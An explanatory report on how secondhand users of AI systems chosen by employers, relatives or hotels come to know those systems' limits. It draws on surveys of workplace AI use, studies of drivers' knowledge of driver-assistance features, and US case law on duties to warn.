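# How AI systems should convey their limits to people who did not choose them

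## People who use an AI system that someone else chose

A secondhand user of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is someone who uses it but had no part in selecting it, configuring it or agreeing its terms. Examples include an office worker whose company has installed an assistant and a hotel guest who talks to the device on the bedside table. The purchaser is whoever selected the system for others to use, even if it was free, so a daughter who puts a free app on her father's tablet counts as a purchaser.

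The purchaser and the user of an AI system have different information about it. Before choosing the system, the purchaser could hear the vendor's claims, read the documentation, go through the settings, and compare the price with the alternatives. This information, which the user did not see, is the purchaser's context. Purchasers may have learned little from it, but they had access to it. The difference matters because every AI system has limits, and a user who does not know them may rely on an answer that needed checking, or give up on a request that would have worked with a small change.

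The definition's boundaries are not always clear. An employee who tried several products for the company and helped choose one is not a secondhand user of it, but a colleague who joined a year later is. Someone who clicks "I accept" at the first login is harder to classify. It seems right to count that person as a secondhand user too, because the employer had already negotiated the tool's contract and the click gave the employee no real part in settling the terms. A worker who pays for a personal subscription and uses it at the office is both purchaser and user.

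### Language models and system prompts

Most of the assistants discussed here run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developer first trains it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then trains it further to answer requests and follow instructions. The model can then draft, summarise, translate and converse on almost any subject. Unlike a washing machine, which has a dial that lists its programmes, a language model has an empty text box that accepts any request, including those it will handle badly.

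A business that builds a product on such a model usually writes a system prompt rather than retraining the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually in ordinary prose, that the software places before every conversation. The model processes these instructions together with whatever the user types, but the user usually sees only the conversation. The organisation that provides the system to users under its own authority is called the deployer.

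Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls the party that chose the system the "operator". Unless the context indicates otherwise, Claude should assume that the operator is not taking part in the conversation and that the user may be unable to see the operator's instructions. In one example, an airline's system prompt forbids discussion of current weather. Anthropic reasons that a new employee given the same order would guess that it was meant to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays, and would tell customers that the subject is off limits. Claude should do the same. The passenger then learns that the topic is off limits, but not why, and may not learn that the model is able to discuss it.

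Lawfare, a publication on law and security, noted that Anthropic makes its system prompts public while other AI laboratories keep theirs private. This does little to help most people who use an AI system someone else chose, because their employer or hotel wrote the prompt that shapes its assistant.

The deployer also has limited control over the system. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions by authority, with a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override and a larger set of adjustable defaults. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does within limits that Anthropic sets, for instance by confining it to the product's main purpose or by stopping users from changing the language of its replies. A refusal may therefore come from either the model's maker or the deployer, and the user generally cannot tell which.

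### Three cases

Three invented cases show what the purchaser's context contains in practice.

An insurance company supplies its claims staff with an assistant that answers questions about policies and drafts letters. The IT department wrote the system prompt, and the staff cannot read it. One employee received an email announcing the tool, with a link.

An older parent lives alone with a companion device, a speaker with a small screen that chats, plays music and gives reminders about medicine. Her daughter bought it, set it up through an app on her own phone and explained the main features over an afternoon.

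A hotel guest arrives late in the evening and asks the room's built-in assistant for extra blankets and a late checkout. A card beside the device reads "Just ask".

| What the purchaser saw and the user did not | The employee's assistant | The parent's companion device | The guest's room assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales claims | A demonstration, with accuracy figures from the vendor's own tests | A product page promising company and peace of mind | A pitch about the kinds of request guests can make |
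| Documentation | An administrator's guide with a list of known problems | A manual stating that the device does not detect falls | A guide to which hotel systems the assistant connects to |
| Settings | The system prompt, and the folders the assistant can search | Emergency contacts, reminders, what the device records | Which departments receive requests, and at what hours staff read them |
| Price | A cheaper tier that runs on a less capable model | A basic subscription without emergency calling | A package without a link to the booking system |
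| Alternatives | Two rival products, one of them better with long documents | A pendant alarm that calls for help | More staff at the front desk overnight |

The cases differ in how easily the user can make up for the missing information. The employee uses the assistant every day, can notice patterns in its mistakes, and can call a help desk. The parent can ask her daughter, if the daughter remembers what she read. The guest has only a few minutes and has not used the device before, and the assistant may wrongly say that the blankets are on their way.

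They also differ in who the deployer is. The insurer and the hotel are both purchaser and deployer, so somebody in each organisation knows, or could look up, the assistant's instructions. The daughter is only the purchaser of the companion device. Its manufacturer is the deployer and wrote the system prompt, which she has never seen.

### Kinds of limit

A limit is something the system cannot do, does unreliably, does not know, or is not permitted to do where it is deployed. The companion device has a limit of ability because it has no sensor that could register a fall. The insurer's assistant has a limit of reliability because it summarises most policies well but occasionally misses an exclusion. Limits of knowledge arise because a model's training stops at some date and because nobody gave it the relevant facts, such as this week's breakfast hours. A system can also lack the authority to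 act, as when the room assistant can pass on a request for a late checkout but only the front desk can grant one. The deployer may also restrict what the system does even though the model is capable of it, as with the airline and the weather.

A published system prompt that Anthropic wrote for a 2025 generation of Claude includes both a limit of knowledge and a restriction. It states that Claude does not know further details of Anthropic's products, because they may have changed since the prompt was last edited, and that Claude does not offer instructions on how to use the web application. The two may look much the same to someone who wants help with the application, since they don't get help in either case.

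The user's sensible next step depends on which kind of limit they have hit. If the system lacks knowledge, the user can often supply the relevant document. If it lacks authority, the user needs a person who has it. If the deployer has restricted it, the user needs to ask somewhere else, where the same model may answer freely. If it lacks the ability, the user needs another tool, which for the parent could be the pendant alarm. When the system replies only that it cannot help, the user has to guess which limit applies.

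Limits of reliability are harder to convey, because users see no sign when they reach one. A summary that omits an exclusion reads as fluently as one that includes it. The purchaser's context may also help least with this kind of limit. Settings and system prompts record what the assistant may do, and a manual can list what it cannot do, but a vendor's accuracy figure is based on the vendor's own tests and may not hold for this insurer's policies.

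### Neighbouring groups

Researchers have named several groups of people who live with technology that others chose. Most of this work concerns smart homes, where one member of the household sets the rules for connected lights, locks, cameras and speakers.

*We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest match, the passenger user. It separates pilot users, who introduce new functions to a smart home, from passenger users, who do not. The study used one-hour interviews and a survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results suggested that such pairings are common in homes with several users and affect how people form habits around devices. In the interviews, homes reflected the values of their pilot users, which made it harder for passengers to work the devices into daily life. That finding plausibly applies to the parent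 with the companion device, who is effectively a passenger user, because her daughter chose the features that reassured the daughter. It applies less well to the guest, who does not live with the hotel's management. The study set out to learn how common the relationship is and what effects it has, not whether passengers know what the devices cannot do.

*User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes* (Schulz, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) called the person who buys, sets up and mainly controls the technology the primary user, and everyone else at home a secondary user. Thirty-five people in 16 homes filled in notebooks of tasks over about two weeks, and some gave interviews afterwards. People's roles influenced how they understood the home and what they counted as "smart". The households were unusually committed, as they were recruited through a smart-home provider's Facebook group and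 each had at least 11 devices. The paper also describes earlier interviews with people whose partners had built a smart home as a hobby. They engaged with the system mainly when it disrupted their routines, and only then began to observe it and take complaints to their partner. If people who use an AI assistant that someone else chose learn the same way, they will discover limits that cause visible trouble but miss those that produce plausible wrong answers.

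Incidental users are a wider group than secondhand users. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *I would have to evaluate their objections*, defined them as people who encounter smart-home devices that someone else owns, controls and configures. They held five focus groups with 21 people and then surveyed 386 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Their definition includes anyone near a device, so a nanny in view of a camera is an incidental user even without ever giving it a command. The hotel guest is both an incidental user and a secondhand user, while the nanny is only an incidental user. The study was about privacy, but one result also bears on limits. Device owners were sometimes unwilling to accommodate incidental users, or expected them first to raise a specific concern that the owner would accept as valid, which is hard for someone who does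 not know what the device does.

*Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) distinguishes more sharply between active secondary users, who operate a housemate's device without owning it or having administrator rights, and passive secondary users, who only live alongside it. Only the active ones are secondhand users.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) uses "secondary stakeholder" for people who influence AI systems broadly but lack a direct contract with one. The 12 people interviewed were researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The paper classes end users as primary stakeholders, so the term doesn't cover the insurance employee, even though it was the company that signed the contract. Part of the paper's argument still applies to secondhand users. It treats meaningful participation as a ladder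 on which being informed comes before consent, and consent before agency, the power to shape the outcome. A secondhand user can be a primary stakeholder and still not have been informed.

Some people only receive what someone else's system produces. A personal agent such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse carries out errands for the person who set it up, and other people may receive messages it wrote. *Post-Userism* (Baumer and Brubaker, 2017) argues that designers who think only about users overlook people who deal with a technology through an intermediary. Anthropic makes a related distinction between principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, and other humans in a conversation, such as the second party when Claude translates for the first. Claude should be honest and considerate towards that second party, but in a negotiation it does not represent their interests. A workable test of whether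 someone is a user, then, is whether the system is there to carry out their requests. The hotel guest is a user because the assistant is there to do what guests ask. The recipient of an agent's email can reply to it, but is not a secondhand user, because the agent works for its owner. Recipients still need to know the agent's limits, especially whether it has authority to commit its owner to anything.

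### How many people are in this position at work

No survey directly counts people who use an AI system that someone else chose, so their number has to be estimated from related questions. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees on 4–19 February 2026. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported that half used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 13% used it daily, and 41% said that their organisation had integrated AI tools. By the second quarter those shares had risen to 52%, 15% and 47%, according to *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026). Some of the employees in that 47% never use the tools, and many people who use AI at work bring their own, so the figure doesn't measure how many use a system chosen for them.

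In March, Ipsos (2026) asked 373 employed Americans where the AI service they used for work came from. All of them had used AI in the past week at least as much for work as for personal purposes. A third used a service that their employer paid for or provided, 50% used their own subscription or none, and 11% used both kinds. So about 44% of this group relied at least partly on a system that came through their employer. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, which covers advanced and emerging economies, reports a similar 42% for employer-provided tools, compared with 70% for free public ones.

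Even 44% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of secondhand use among such workers, because "provided by the employer" does not always mean chosen by the employer. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), its report on the Ipsos data, notes that some frequent users ask their employer for a subscription. It also suggests that Microsoft Copilot is so prevalent because it comes bundled with Microsoft 365, the office software that many companies license. In that case, the employer may have meant to buy a word processor and email and received the assistant with them.

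Estimates of how many workers must use AI vary much more. SurveyMonkey (2026), polling with the broadcaster CNBC in the third quarter of 2026, found that 6% worked at a company that required AI use, 34% at one where it was optional and 55% at one with no official policy. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) also found 6%, among 2,078 US workers. Ticong (2026), in *Widespread AI Use Masks a Growing Workplace Readiness Gap*, reported a survey by the education company Study.com in which 21% had to use AI as part of their core job and another 45% felt encouraged or expected to use it. Omni Calculator (2026), an online calculator site, surveyed 918 employed adults and found that 22% had official tools they were expected to use. The highest figure comes from the job-application site AIResumeBuilder.com, which surveyed 1,295 business leaders and concluded that 58% of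 companies require AI use, 24% in every role and the rest in particular roles, according to CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds*.

Much of this spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. The 58% is a share of companies, based on their leaders' reports, and a company counts even if it requires AI in only one department. Omni Calculator asked about being expected to use AI, which is weaker than being required to. Differences in who answered may also matter, but they can't explain all of the spread, because 89% of the Founder Reports sample had used AI for work, far above Gallup's figure, and that survey still produced one of the two lowest estimates. At most, these surveys support an estimate of between 6% and 21% for the share of workers who say they are strictly required to use AI. Using an AI system that someone else chose is more common than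 that, because it also includes employees who use the company's assistant voluntarily but had no say in which assistant it was.

Gallup's data also give a rough idea of how much less employees know about AI adoption when they are further from the decision. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup asked 23,068 employees whether their organisation had implemented AI (Kemp, 2025, *AI Use at Work Rises*). HR Grapevine (2025) reported that 7% of leaders did not know, compared with 16% of managers and 26% of individual contributors, the employees who manage nobody.

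## Whether buying a system teaches its limits

Gallup's figures on who knows about AI adoption do not show that the people who chose a system know what it cannot do. The usual argument that purchasers know more has four premises, the last of which should follow from the others:

1. Sellers tell purchasers about the system's limits.
2. Purchasers learn what sellers tell them.
3. Nobody tells the other users.
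4. The other users therefore know less about the limits than the purchasers do.

The fourth claim follows only if people learn a system's limits mainly by being told about them. If they learn mainly by using the system, a buyer and a colleague with the same amount of practice may know roughly the same amount about its limits, whatever the seller said.

Most of the direct evidence comes from driver assistance, car features that help with driving but require the driver to stay attentive. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane, while lane keeping steers only when the car approaches the edge. Owner's manuals list many of these features' limits, so researchers can test whether drivers know them. Many people also use these features in cars that someone else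 chose.

### What sellers told car buyers

Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 US drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring clubs. They recruited the drivers in August and September 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and included only people who had recently driven a car with at least one of the three features. Of these drivers, 1,177 had bought their main car new in the past five years and 1,090 had bought it used. Used-car buyers also choose their car, but they often deal with a seller who knows it less well. Almost all the new cars came from a dealer for that make, compared with 43% of the used ones.

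Among buyers of cars with adaptive cruise control, 66% of new-car buyers and 52% of used-car buyers recalled the seller mentioning the feature. They mostly recalled hearing what it was for and how to use it. For example, 41% of new-car buyers recalled the seller explaining its purpose, and 34% recalled hearing how to turn it on and off. Only 12% of new-car buyers and 6% of used-car buyers recalled the seller saying when it might not work as expected. For lane centering, the figures were 10% and 7%.

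These answers rely on memories, some of them five years old, and around a tenth of buyers said they could not remember what information they got. Some sellers probably gave warnings that buyers have since forgotten. That would support the first premise but weaken the second, because a forgotten warning does not help the driver now.

The new-car buyers were about four times as likely to remember the seller praising adaptive cruise control as to remember hearing when it might fail. Of these buyers, 47% recalled the seller giving a favourable opinion of the feature, 4% a mixed one and 1% an unfavourable one.

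Buyers may not learn a system's limits partly because many sellers do not know them. For *How are car buyers and car sellers currently informed about ADAS?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020) surveyed drivers and car sellers in the Netherlands. Almost 40% of the sellers had received too little information about driver assistance features, or none, and independent dealers were less well informed than brand dealers. Almost a quarter of the drivers had received no information when they bought their car. Among those who had received some, only 9% could try the features out before taking the car home. Auto Express' *Drivers baffled by in-car safety assistance systems* reports that a DG Cities survey in Britain found that 40% of drivers did not get enough information when they bought their car.

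The first premise is therefore mostly false for cars, but it may hold better for some buyers of AI systems. The insurer's IT department had an administrator's guide, and someone there had a professional duty to read it. The daughter who bought a companion device from a product page is much more like a car buyer.

### What car buyers know

Mason and colleagues tested drivers' knowledge instead of relying on drivers' own estimates of it. Every respondent judged 28 statements true or false, 16 about adaptive cruise control and 12 about lane centering, and rated their confidence in each answer. The statements included a false one, that adaptive cruise control provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent, and a true one, that sun glare may affect lane centering.

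New-car buyers judged 64.7% of the statements about adaptive cruise control correctly, and used-car buyers 65.1%. On lane centering, they scored 66.8% and 67.2%. Guessing on every statement would give a score of about 50%. If buyers guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 65% means they knew about 30% of the answers.

The two groups differed more in how they rated themselves. For adaptive cruise control, 44% of new-car buyers and 38% of used-car buyers chose the highest rating, saying they understood the system and felt confident about using a similar one in another vehicle. For lane centering, the shares were 38% and 31%. New-car buyers were also slightly more confident in their individual answers. They seem to be a little more confident but no more knowledgeable, although the researchers did not adjust for differences between the groups, such as the new-car buyers' higher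 incomes.

The survey cannot show whether a seller's explanation teaches buyers anything. New-car buyers scored no better than used-car buyers, but only 12% of them had heard about failures, compared with 6% of used-car buyers. With so small a gap, even an explanation that raised a buyer's score by 20 points would raise the new-car average by only about 1.2 points more than the used-car average. The difference between the two averages is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so the survey could easily miss an effect of that size. The equal scores do show that buying new, as cars are now sold, does not leave people better informed, though better sales conversations might.

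Research on training gives some support for that. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025) reports that training improved drivers' understanding of what the features can and cannot do. In some comparisons, certain kinds of training also led to faster responses or steadier steering, but these effects were inconsistent, and there was no evidence that drivers made better decisions. So people can learn limits from instruction, but it is less clear that they then drive differently.

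Buyers in the 2026 survey mostly taught themselves about adaptive cruise control. About half of those with an owner's manual had read about the feature in it, but among buyers who had tried to learn about it, the most common method was driving with it. Buyers also rated driving as the source that added most to their understanding. Around 60% of both groups had driven a car with the feature before they bought their own, so a used-car buyer who got no information from the seller may have learned from an earlier car, perhaps a borrowed one. This weakens the step to the fourth premise, because the purchase is only one of several occasions on which people learn.

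### The survey that found a gap

An earlier survey suggests the opposite. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, commissioned a survey of 402 people who bought their cars new and 362 who bought them used. All the cars were 2016–19 models with driver assistance as standard. According to IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* (2022), 84% of new-car buyers knew that their car had blind spot warning, compared with 72% of used-car buyers. 77% of new-car buyers and 66% of used-car buyers could accurately describe what lane departure warning does.

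The journal version, *New and used vehicle buyers' awareness, understanding, and trust* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2023), adjusted for the owner's age and gender, how much the features mattered to the buyer beforehand, and how well the buyer thought the seller had explained them. New-car buyers still had greater awareness, understanding and trust than used-car buyers. Mason and colleagues, reviewing the study, note that the awareness gap was statistically significant for only one of the four features, so it is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

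The two surveys probably disagree because they measured different things. The IIHS survey measured whether buyers knew their car had a feature and what it was for. Mason and colleagues tested more detailed knowledge of how two features behave, including where they fail. A buyer can know that the car has adaptive cruise control, describe it correctly and still believe it will brake for anything in the road. Mason and colleagues also surveyed only people who said they had recently driven a car with one of the features, and dropped those who then said they were unfamiliar with all of them. That would have removed many of the least aware used-car buyers, who may account for much of the IIHS gap.

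Even owners can be unaware of the features their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars whose makers list adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% wrongly believed it lacked lane keeping. Owners who were both correct and confident tended to mention having used the feature before, clear feedback from the car, or an explanation from the dealer. A dealer's explanation may therefore help owners learn that their car has a feature, even if it leaves out the feature's limits.

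One IIHS result suggests that getting sellers to talk more is not enough. More used-car buyers than new-car buyers said that the salesperson had discussed the features at length, demonstrated them on a test drive and provided online training. But new-car buyers were more likely to have heard details, such as how to adjust the settings or when adaptive cruise control might be useful. IIHS suggests that used-car sellers may not be giving very useful information. Someone buying an AI system could likewise sit through a long demonstration without hearing about its known problems.

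### Owners lean towards saying yes

Two people can get the same test score but differ in a way that matters for safety. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 statements, each saying that a car can do something, and ten of them are true. Ann agrees with nine of the true statements and six of the false ones. Ben agrees with four of the true statements and one of the false ones. Both get 13 of the 20 right, or 65%, about the average in the AAA survey. But Ann believes the car can do six things it can't, and Ben only one.

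Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates what Ann and Ben have in common from what sets them apart. It counts a yes to a real ability as a hit and a yes to an imaginary one as a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the two kinds of statement apart. Bias is how readily the person says yes whatever the truth. A common measure of bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

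where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A negative c means a leaning towards yes. Ann's c is about −0.77 and Ben's about +0.77, while their sensitivity is identical.

In *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) applied this method to 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping and 262 non-owners. The participants lived in the United States or Canada. They answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to 51 items on adaptive cruise control and 38 on lane keeping, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers recoded the items so that each described an ability.

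The researchers used the confidence ratings to rank each person's answers from a fully confident yes to a fully confident no. From that ranking they measured sensitivity as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a person leans more towards yes on a randomly chosen real ability than on a randomly chosen imaginary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect knowledge gives 1.

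| | Owners | Non-owners | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, adaptive cruise control | 0.62 | 0.59 | No |
| Sensitivity, lane keeping | 0.64 | 0.64 | No |
| Bias (c), adaptive cruise control | −0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Bias (c), lane keeping | −0.27 | −0.05 | Yes |

Owners were therefore no better than non-owners at identifying real abilities, and both groups were closer to guessing than to full knowledge. Owners were, however, more inclined to say yes. In an earlier paper that used part of the same data, the two researchers found that owners did slightly better on adaptive cruise control overall, at 52% against 47%, but were about equally ignorant of its limitations.

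Owners and non-owners both erred mostly by overrating the system, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. On items where a mistake meant overrating it, participants got 39–45% wrong, compared with fewer than 25% on items where a mistake meant underrating it. They were fairly confident in these wrong answers. Over a third of each group wrongly thought that lane keeping would steer around a hazard.

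Owners may be more generous because they already liked the features and bought the car partly for them. They may also have heard a sales pitch, which in the AAA survey was far more often favourable than not, or the feature may have worked nearly every time. DeGuzman and Donmez favour the last explanation. They cite a survey of Tesla Autopilot users in which only 14% had met two or more unexpected behaviours, and an on-road study in which drivers forgot limitations from the manual that they never encountered. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The researchers do conclude that nobody can expect drivers to remember every limitation, and suggest teaching them their own role instead.

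Partway through the study, DeGuzman and Donmez found that 20 of 138 respondents had used one of the features without owning a car that had it. These respondents were the closest the study had to secondhand users. DeGuzman and Donmez expected too few such people for a separate group, so they excluded them and from then on accepted only owners and people who had never used either feature. The study therefore compares purchasers with people who do not use the system at all, which leaves an important gap for this report.

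The comparison is also a little uneven because owners answered about their own car, while non-owners answered about any current system. The questionnaires listed unequal numbers of true and false abilities, which the researchers say may have affected their estimates.

### What borrowers and renters hear

People who borrow a car from a friend, or from a relative outside the household, fit the description of secondhand users almost completely. Renters fit it less well, because they sign a contract and may choose a class of car, though they seldom choose its driver assistance. Mason and colleagues questioned 909 borrowers and 379 renters who had driven a car with driver assistance in the past three months.

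When the car had adaptive cruise control, 40% of borrowers and 19% of renters said that someone had mentioned it when they first used the car. Only 10% of all the borrowers and 2% of all the renters discussed it for at least five minutes. Borrowers were probably told more often because the owner knew both them and the car, and in many cases may have been sitting beside them. A rental clerk may not know which features a given car has.

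People used the feature even when they had not been told about it. Among those who said the car had adaptive cruise control, 78% of renters used it, compared with 64% of borrowers, although renters had heard less about it.

The true shares of people who heard something are probably lower than 40% and 19%, because these questions were open only to borrowers and renters who had reported that the car had at least one driver assistance feature. People who never noticed any were left out, and they are the least likely to have had a conversation about these features.

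A small Norwegian study suggests what drivers do when nobody explains a new car to them. In *How do Car Owners Familiarize and Adapt to Unfamiliar Vehicle Technologies?*, Uhlving, Høye and Weyde (2024) asked eight drivers to imagine that they had rented an unfamiliar new car and to talk through their preparations. The drivers adjusted the mirrors and the seat. One checked which assistance features the car had and which were on. Three others explored the screen, mostly to find the navigation and connect their phones.

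The researchers also interviewed six people from the car trade, including staff of rental and car-sharing companies. One described customers who reported a fault in the front suspension because the steering wheel had jolted. An inspection found nothing wrong. Lane assist had been on by default, and the customers had mistaken its normal action for a defect.

Company cars are a closer parallel to the workplace assistant, though some employees choose their own model. *How often do people use ITS/ADAS provisions in their vehicles?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, describes a study which concluded that many business drivers did not know what assistance their car had, and that those who knew were likely to use it. In the trade press, Business Motoring's *Fleet drivers lack knowledge of ADAS, i247 roundtable finds* reports that, according to a vendor, 52% of company car drivers got no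 guidance at handover and 7% got a thorough safety walkthrough. Those figures deserve some caution because the vendor's director was on the panel that discussed the problem.

The third premise is therefore roughly right for cars, though the difference is one of degree. Renters hear much less than buyers, but borrowers hear only somewhat less than people who buy used.

### Nobody has reported what secondhand users know

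The table below compares the four groups in the AAA survey. The row on manuals covers only people who said the car had one.

| Adaptive cruise control | New-car buyers | Used-car buyers | Borrowers | Renters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure whether the car had it | 8% | 12% | 16% | 23% |
| Someone mentioned it | 66% | 52% | 40% | 19% |
| Someone said when it might not work | 12% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
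| Read about it in the manual | 51% | 48% | 28% | 20% |
| Right answers on the knowledge test | 65% | 65% | Not reported | Not reported |

The figures that would settle the fourth premise are missing. Borrowers and renters took the same knowledge test as everyone else, because it came early in the questionnaire, but Mason and colleagues report scores only for new-car and used-car buyers. They also asked borrowers and renters whether anyone had explained when the feature might not work, but do not report the answers. The questionnaire also had questions for people whose main car was bought by someone else, such as a spouse or an employer. These people are secondhand users every day, but the paper gives no results for them. Mason and colleagues found no earlier research on what borrowers and renters know. DeGuzman and Donmez also left these people out of their study, so there are still no figures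 for true secondhand users.

Buyers scored about 65% on a test where guessing gives 50%, so borrowers can be at most about 15 points behind unless they hold more false beliefs than a guesser would. Many borrowers and renters also own a car with the same features, so their average is probably closer to the buyers' score than to 50%. Buyers and borrowers might differ more in bias than in knowledge. In the 2021 study, non-owners were less inclined than owners to credit the car with abilities, so a person new to a feature may know little about it but be cautious. That caution may not survive a week of trouble-free driving in a rented car. The Iowa researchers could probably test much of this with the data they already have, by comparing borrowers who have no such features on their own car with everyone else.

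### Offering the information is not enough

If secondhand users do know less, written information might help them, but few people in Mason and colleagues' survey read it when offered. At the end of the survey, the researchers showed 3,582 people, slightly more than they kept for the main analysis, a link to a website about driver assistance that took around five minutes to read in full. Only 397 (11%) opened it, and 156 (4%) viewed any of the information. The researchers had planned to test whether readers scored better four weeks later, but only 57 of the 973 people who completed that follow-up had viewed the material, too few to tell whether it had improved their scores.

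They also randomly varied the message that came with the link. When the message was a plain thank-you, 14% of people opened the link. That fell to 10% when the message added that safe use depends on understanding what the systems can and cannot do, and to 6% when it told people how many test questions they had answered correctly. It isn't clear why showing people the gaps in their knowledge didn't make them more curious. Some may have found their score good enough, and others may have found it discouraging.

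The test conditions were unfavorable to the material, since people had just spent about 20 minutes on a paid survey and had no car in front of them. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes a small on-road study meant to resemble renting or borrowing a car. The researchers offered participants a quick start guide and a tutorial in the vehicle, and most engaged with them. They measured only engagement, not whether the training worked. Still, the contrast with the survey suggests that people are more willing to learn about a system when they are about to use it.

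People's stated interest in learning also depends on how they come to use a vehicle. In the 2026 survey, 88% of respondents wanted to learn about a vehicle's systems when buying or leasing a new one, 70% when buying or leasing a used one, 44% when renting, and 36% when borrowing one or driving one for work. (The summary by Mason and colleagues gives 92% for new vehicles and 73% for used ones, apparently because it leaves out people who were not interested on any occasion.) Among those who were interested, 29% would spend more than half an hour learning about a new car, but only 8% would do so for a borrowed one. Low interest is reasonable when someone borrows a car for a few days, but less so for a work vehicle, which an employee may drive for years. The low figure for work vehicles suggests that staff may not study their company's AI assistant unprompted.

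### What carries over to AI assistants

The car surveys found that choosing a system is weak evidence of knowing its limits, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Sellers of AI products have the same reasons as car dealers to emphasise what works. A large organisation that tests a product on its own documents before buying may be an exception, but the surveys covered only individual buyers. Even in such an organisation, the testers would still need to tell the claims staff what they learned.

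Other findings carry over less well because AI assistants change more often. A car's cruise control mostly keeps the limits it had when the car left the factory, although some makers now send software updates. A vendor can replace the model behind an assistant, and a deployer can rewrite the system prompt, without the user noticing. What a purchaser learned about the limits in March may be out of date by September. An employee who uses the assistant daily could then know its current behaviour better than the manager who chose it, which would reverse the fourth premise.

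Learning by use, the method drivers rely on most, is also likely to work less well. When lane assist pulls at the wheel, the driver notices, even if he or she blames the suspension. Nothing alerts the user when a policy summary omits an exclusion, so practice may only increase the user's trust, as trouble-free driving may have done for the owners in the 2021 study.

IIHS proposed that the car's own screen could alert drivers to a feature and explain it in a short video, as a phone does after an update, so that drivers would not depend on the seller for the information. An AI assistant can go further by answering questions about its limits from whoever is using it, when those limits matter. The hotel guest could ask whether the room assistant can grant a late checkout, and would not need the sales pitch, the guide or the manager who read them. We cannot learn from the car research whether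 the answer would be true, because drivers cannot ask adaptive cruise control about its limits.

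## Who has a duty to tell the user

Sellers seldom tell car buyers about the limits of a car's features, and borrowers and renters hear less about the features in general. This raises the question of who should tell them. US courts have dealt with a similar question for decades, because dangerous products often injure people who did not buy them. The courts ask when a maker may warn only the purchaser and when it must warn the user directly.

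### When warning the purchaser is enough

Much of this law draws on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of judge-made law from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement binds a state's courts only if they adopt it. Section 388 of the second Restatement (1965) makes suppliers of dangerous products liable if they fail to take reasonable care to warn the people they should expect to use them. Under comment n to that section, when a product reaches the user through someone else, warning the purchaser is enough only if the supplier can reasonably expect the warning to get through to the people who need it to stay safe.

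A boating accident in Utah tested how far the duty extends. Craig Feasel was a passenger in Monty Martinez's fishing boat when it struck something and threw both men into the water. Martinez was not wearing the cord that stops the engine if the driver goes overboard, so the boat kept circling, and the propeller hit Feasel at least three times. The boat and engine manuals covered the cord, and a checklist beside the throttle mentioned it. The manufacturers argued that they had warned the buyer and could rely on him to tell his passengers.

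Chief Justice Durrant (2021), in *Feasel v. Tracker Marine LLC*, wrote for a unanimous Utah Supreme Court that makers owe the warning to a product's ultimate user, even one who bought nothing, such as the purchaser's relative or guest. Makers can sometimes meet that duty by warning the purchaser, depending on how grave the risk is, how likely the purchaser is to pass the warning on, and how feasible and effective a direct warning would be. The court did not decide whether these makers had done enough, and sent the case back for a lower court to apply this test.

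The court also held that the greater the risk, the more specific a warning must be. The engine maker's safety manager had testified that an explicit warning about circling boats would probably lead more drivers to wear the cord. A notice that an AI assistant "can make mistakes" can be criticized, like an instruction to check the cord, for leaving out what goes wrong.

The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) requires a supplier to prove that it adequately warned the purchaser, or that it sold to a purchaser it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the purchaser to warn others.

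William Webb, a warehouseman and driver, handled asbestos cement pipe in the 1970s and later developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of asbestos to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville. An expert for Webb knew of no US company that understood asbestos better than Johns-Manville. The court still upheld the jury's verdict against Special Electric, because a purchaser's expertise does not guarantee that the purchaser will warn anyone else. The purchaser may even have a commercial reason to keep quiet, if a warning would make its own product less attractive.

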